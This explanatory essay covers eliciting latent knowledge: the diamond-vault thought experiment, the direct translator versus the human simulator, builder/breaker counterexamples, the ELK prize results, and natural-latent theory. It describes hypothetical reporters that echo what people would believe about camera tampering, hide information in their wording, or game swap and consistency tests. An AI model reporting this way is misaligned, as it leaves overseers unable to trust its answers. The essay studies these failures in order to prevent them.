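Even if a neural network's knowledge turned out to be a Bayesian network, and researchers could read every arrow and table in it, its variables might not match human concepts. As Wentworth argued about labels, somebody has to match each node with a thing in the world, and there may be no node for "rain" or "diamond". A person would then need a second translation, from the network's variables to familiar ones.

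*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, calls this problem ontology identification. An ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a trained model to report facts that it uses to make predictions but doesn't show in its ordinary output.

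### The diamond vault

In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault whose equipment is too complicated for a person to operate. A neural network, the predictor, predicts future camera footage from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera, also leads to footage that looks good. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculation, but it outputs only a video.

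Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in cases they can't judge.

To look for ways this could fail, they assume that the predictor uses a Bayesian network. The predictor fixes the values of the nodes for the actions and the first part of the footage, infers the others, and outputs a probability distribution over the second part. The person who labels the training cases also reasons with a Bayesian network, but one with different nodes.

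This is a test case, not a claim about real networks, which they expect to use a messy mixture of heuristics, deduction and other methods. They want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, including this way. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make an honest reporter easier to train.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

People want the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes each of the person's nodes from the predictor's nodes. In the report's example, the predictor has a node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is there. The person has one node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator searches the positions until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the person's values covers that position.

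Suppose the vault extends from 0 to 10 metres in each direction. A diamond at (5, 5, 1) is inside the vault. If the diamond is at (240, 80, 1), the translator must also check the surrounding nodes for a pack, because a pack moves and can't be defined by a fixed list of positions. If the predictor assigns probability to several positions, the translator adds up the probabilities of those inside the vault. With 0.02 for the pedestal, 0.01 for the rest of the vault and 0.97 for positions inside the pack, the person's node gets 0.03 for "inside the vault".

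A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage. It does not use the nodes for positions.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber openly takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
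| A robber takes it behind a crooked photograph | An obvious fake | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect fake image | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters answer them correctly. If the training data contain only such cases, the two reporters have the same error, so the data don't favor the translator during gradient descent. Mistakes in the labels favor the simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 cases, the translator's answers differ from 50 labels, while a perfect simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches every label.

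Testing more cases wouldn't help, because the ones that would distinguish the two reporters are the ones that people would label wrongly.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter.

The builder's first three proposals are meant to improve the labels. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. An observer might not think of the software flaw the operator used, so a reporter that simulated the observer would make mistakes. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough observer, who checks for every flaw a person could think of, would avoid those mistakes and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

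The next proposal is for AI assistants to help people learn that physics. The breaker replies that training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to acquire such knowledge than doing science in a form people can follow. People could instead search directly for the Bayesian network that predicts best and adopt it as their own. But that network might not have a node for diamonds, which would leave them with the original translation problem.

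The other proposals add a penalty during training that is meant to fall more heavily on the human simulator:

| Penalise a reporter if it… | Why this might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| is complicated | The translator needs definitions of human concepts but not a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, the definitions are more complicated than the model of human reasoning |
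| uses a lot of computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's inferences | The cost of simulating a person may stay the same while the cost of translation grows with the predictor |
| depends on nodes the predictor computes late | The predictor works out the theft before the final footage | If a robber disables the camera first, it may be clear that people will suspect nothing before it is clear whether the theft will happen |
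| works with many different predictors | The translator relies on the details of one predictor, whereas the simulator needs only footage and actions | The simulator can check which predictor it is attached to and give nonsense answers for any other |
| gives inconsistent answers to similar cases | The simulator reports tampering only where people would notice it | The simulator can learn to pass the checks that people apply |

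They had the most hope for the penalty on computation. If a training set had hard enough inference problems, reusing the predictor's work might take less computation than any other way of answering. They could not rule out that somebody would find such a training set.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Including 24 honourable mentions, the awards totalled $274,000. Each winning proposal had overcome the counterexamples already on the list, but the organisers found a new counterexample for each family of winners.

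One winner proposed that a reporter's answers should change gradually. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then in half a second, and so on, until the tenth attempt takes 2 milliseconds and happens between two frames. The world has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, and the translator's answer stays the same, but the simulator switches to reporting that the diamond is safe. However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its activations but greatly changes what they describe.

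Another popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. True answers should help, but the reporter could also help by encoding information in its choice of words. If people standardised the wording, it could encode the information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

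A third idea resembles the swap tests for subnetworks. Researchers would make the smallest change to the predictor's activations that reverses one of the reporter's answers, rerun the rest of the predictor, and see whether the other answers change sensibly. A bad reporter could pass by treating one small part of the activations as a signal. When researchers alter that part, the reporter decodes which hypothetical they are testing and gives the answers a person would expect.

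These counterexamples set a demanding standard, because one possible failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a proposal. Many also depend on simulating a person being simpler or faster than translating, which may not hold for a given network. Christiano put the chance that a solution to the worst case exists at perhaps 50%.

### Probes as reporters

A probe is a small model trained to read a property from a network's activations, so it is also a reporter. The directions for truthfulness in language models' activations are an example. But people decided which statements to label "true", so such a direction might track either the facts the model relies on or what people would say, and the two agree on correctly labelled statements.

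To separate them, an experimenter could train the probe on labels from someone less well informed, then test it on questions that this person gets wrong. If the model's output repeats the person's errors while the probe gives the right answers, the probe is reading something other than an imitation of that person, though it could still be reading an imitation of someone better informed. The Alignment Research Center raises this objection to training on a series of increasingly careful judges, because a reporter may learn to predict a judge who is somewhat more careful than any in the series but would still miss some tampering.

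A good score on held-out examples wouldn't prove that a translation is correct either. Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps scored well on such examples but did worse on unfamiliar names. For a vault, the important test would be a new kind of tampering, but experimenters can stage only the kinds they have thought of.

### Natural latents

Theory gives some reason to hope that certain concepts must be translatable. A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the unknown bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observed things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. They call Alice's latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

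- Mediation: given Λ, the observed parts are independent, so P(x₁, x₂ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) P(x₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: Λ can be worked out from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

They prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. The exact case has a short proof. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and two independent quantities are always equal only if both are constant. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

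The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is a function of each of them only if it meets the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so translation works in both directions.

For example, suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody draws a coin and flips it 22 times, in two batches of 11. Alice's latent is the kind of coin. Given the kind, the batches are independent, and the majority result in either batch identifies the kind correctly in all but 0.03% of cases, so her latent is very nearly natural. Even if Bob has no concept of kinds of coin and just remembers the first 11 flips, Alice's concept can be computed from his memory. If each batch were a single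 flip, that flip would indicate the wrong kind 10% of the time, so redundancy would fail and the guarantee would no longer apply.

Rain in the pavement network also fails to be a natural latent over a wet pavement and a wet umbrella, for the same reason. The two observations are independent given rain, but a wet pavement alone doesn't establish whether it rained, because the probability of rain given a wet pavement is 0.457.

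The theorem also covers approximate latents. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about what she noted, most of it from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about what she noted, and the actual figure is about 0.04.

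With more than two parts, the definition has a stricter and a looser version. The paper requires the latent to be recoverable from each part alone. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier forum post by the same authors, requires only that it be recoverable from all the parts but one, whichever one is left out. Over 1,000 rolls, the bias of a die meets the looser condition, because any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate, but it fails the stricter one, because no single roll reveals it. The exact average of the rolls is not a natural latent, because the rolls are not independent given that average. Anyone who knew it and 999 of the rolls could calculate the last one.

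### Limits of the theorem

Exact natural latents hardly ever exist. A forum post from June 2026, *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"*, considers a random bit and a copy of it, each seen by a different observer. If the copy is perfect, both observers know the shared bit with certainty. If a random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two bits still share 0.955 bits of information, but the observers can't compute anything informative that they are certain to agree on.

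Its sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, calculates how close two observers can get. If each sees a long run of rolls of the same biased die, the other's run adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. Half a bit makes only a small difference in practice. For a nearly fair coin flipped 1,000 times, it narrows the uncertainty about the bias from about 1.6 percentage points to about 1.1.

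A more serious problem arises if the agents' predictions differ slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, yet one agent's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message and the other's is empty. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls this the main remaining loophole but notes that the agents could settle the difference by experiment. In this example, sending one message through the channel would be enough.

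The paper's theorem also requires that the observations determine the latents, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell had thought they could prove that whenever a natural latent with some randomness exists, a nearly deterministic one does too. They later reported a fatal flaw in the proof, so it is still unknown how widely the paper's theorem applies.

The theorem allows for approximation, which makes its guarantee weakest for rare, hidden events, the ones that a reporter is supposed to reveal. In the vault example, suppose the cameras always show the diamond, but in one case in 1,000 a robber has stolen it and faked the footage perfectly. The footage then leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence is very nearly a natural concept over the footage from two cameras. But a predictor with no variable for theft would also satisfy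 the theorem's bound, because missing every theft adds just 0.011 bits of error on average.

Even a perfect guarantee would establish only that a translation exists. A predictor that simulated every atom in the vault would determine where the diamond is, but somebody would still have to find the function from atoms to diamonds, which could be very complicated. Training might find a human simulator instead. With the theorem, Alice can check her own concept against the observations without looking inside Bob's model, so people could look for concepts that are likely to translate before searching a network for them.

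### Whether networks converge on shared concepts

Wentworth and Lorell expect many different minds to use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two observations, which makes it useful to a predictor with limited capacity. It also contains everything that both observations reveal independently, so a system that must cope with losing one input should tend to track it. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as intuition, not a theorem about training. A commenter on their earlier post thinks it is still unclear which environments and agents give rise to many natural latents.

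They also point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so babies must already have picked out most of the things a word could plausibly mean. They add that separate neural networks can sometimes be merged, or parts of one grafted onto another, which would be surprising if the networks had nothing in common internally. They also read a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues as suggesting that modern networks largely converge on common representations.

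The belief states that Shai and colleagues found in transformers are a clearer case of convergence because the correct belief states were known. However, the data came only from small hidden Markov models.

Other experiments show less agreement. Paulo and Belrose found mismatched latents in pairs of sparse autoencoders, but both autoencoders in a pair were trained on the same activations, so the mismatch shows that the tool is unstable, not that the language models are. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks are better evidence of divergence because the networks themselves differed.

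Different mechanisms can still carry the same information, as the readable board in the Othello network shows. The theorem concerns what we can learn about one variable from another, so evidence of untidy mechanisms doesn't refute it, though it suggests that the translation could be long.

Christiano and colleagues worried most about mismatches too messy to describe as higher-level or lower-level versions of human concepts, and they expected such mismatches to occur. They thought an AI system was unlikely to replace our physics with a deeper theory, such as one based on vibrating strings. They pointed out that researchers could already recognise some of the structure inside language models but could not recognise much of it.
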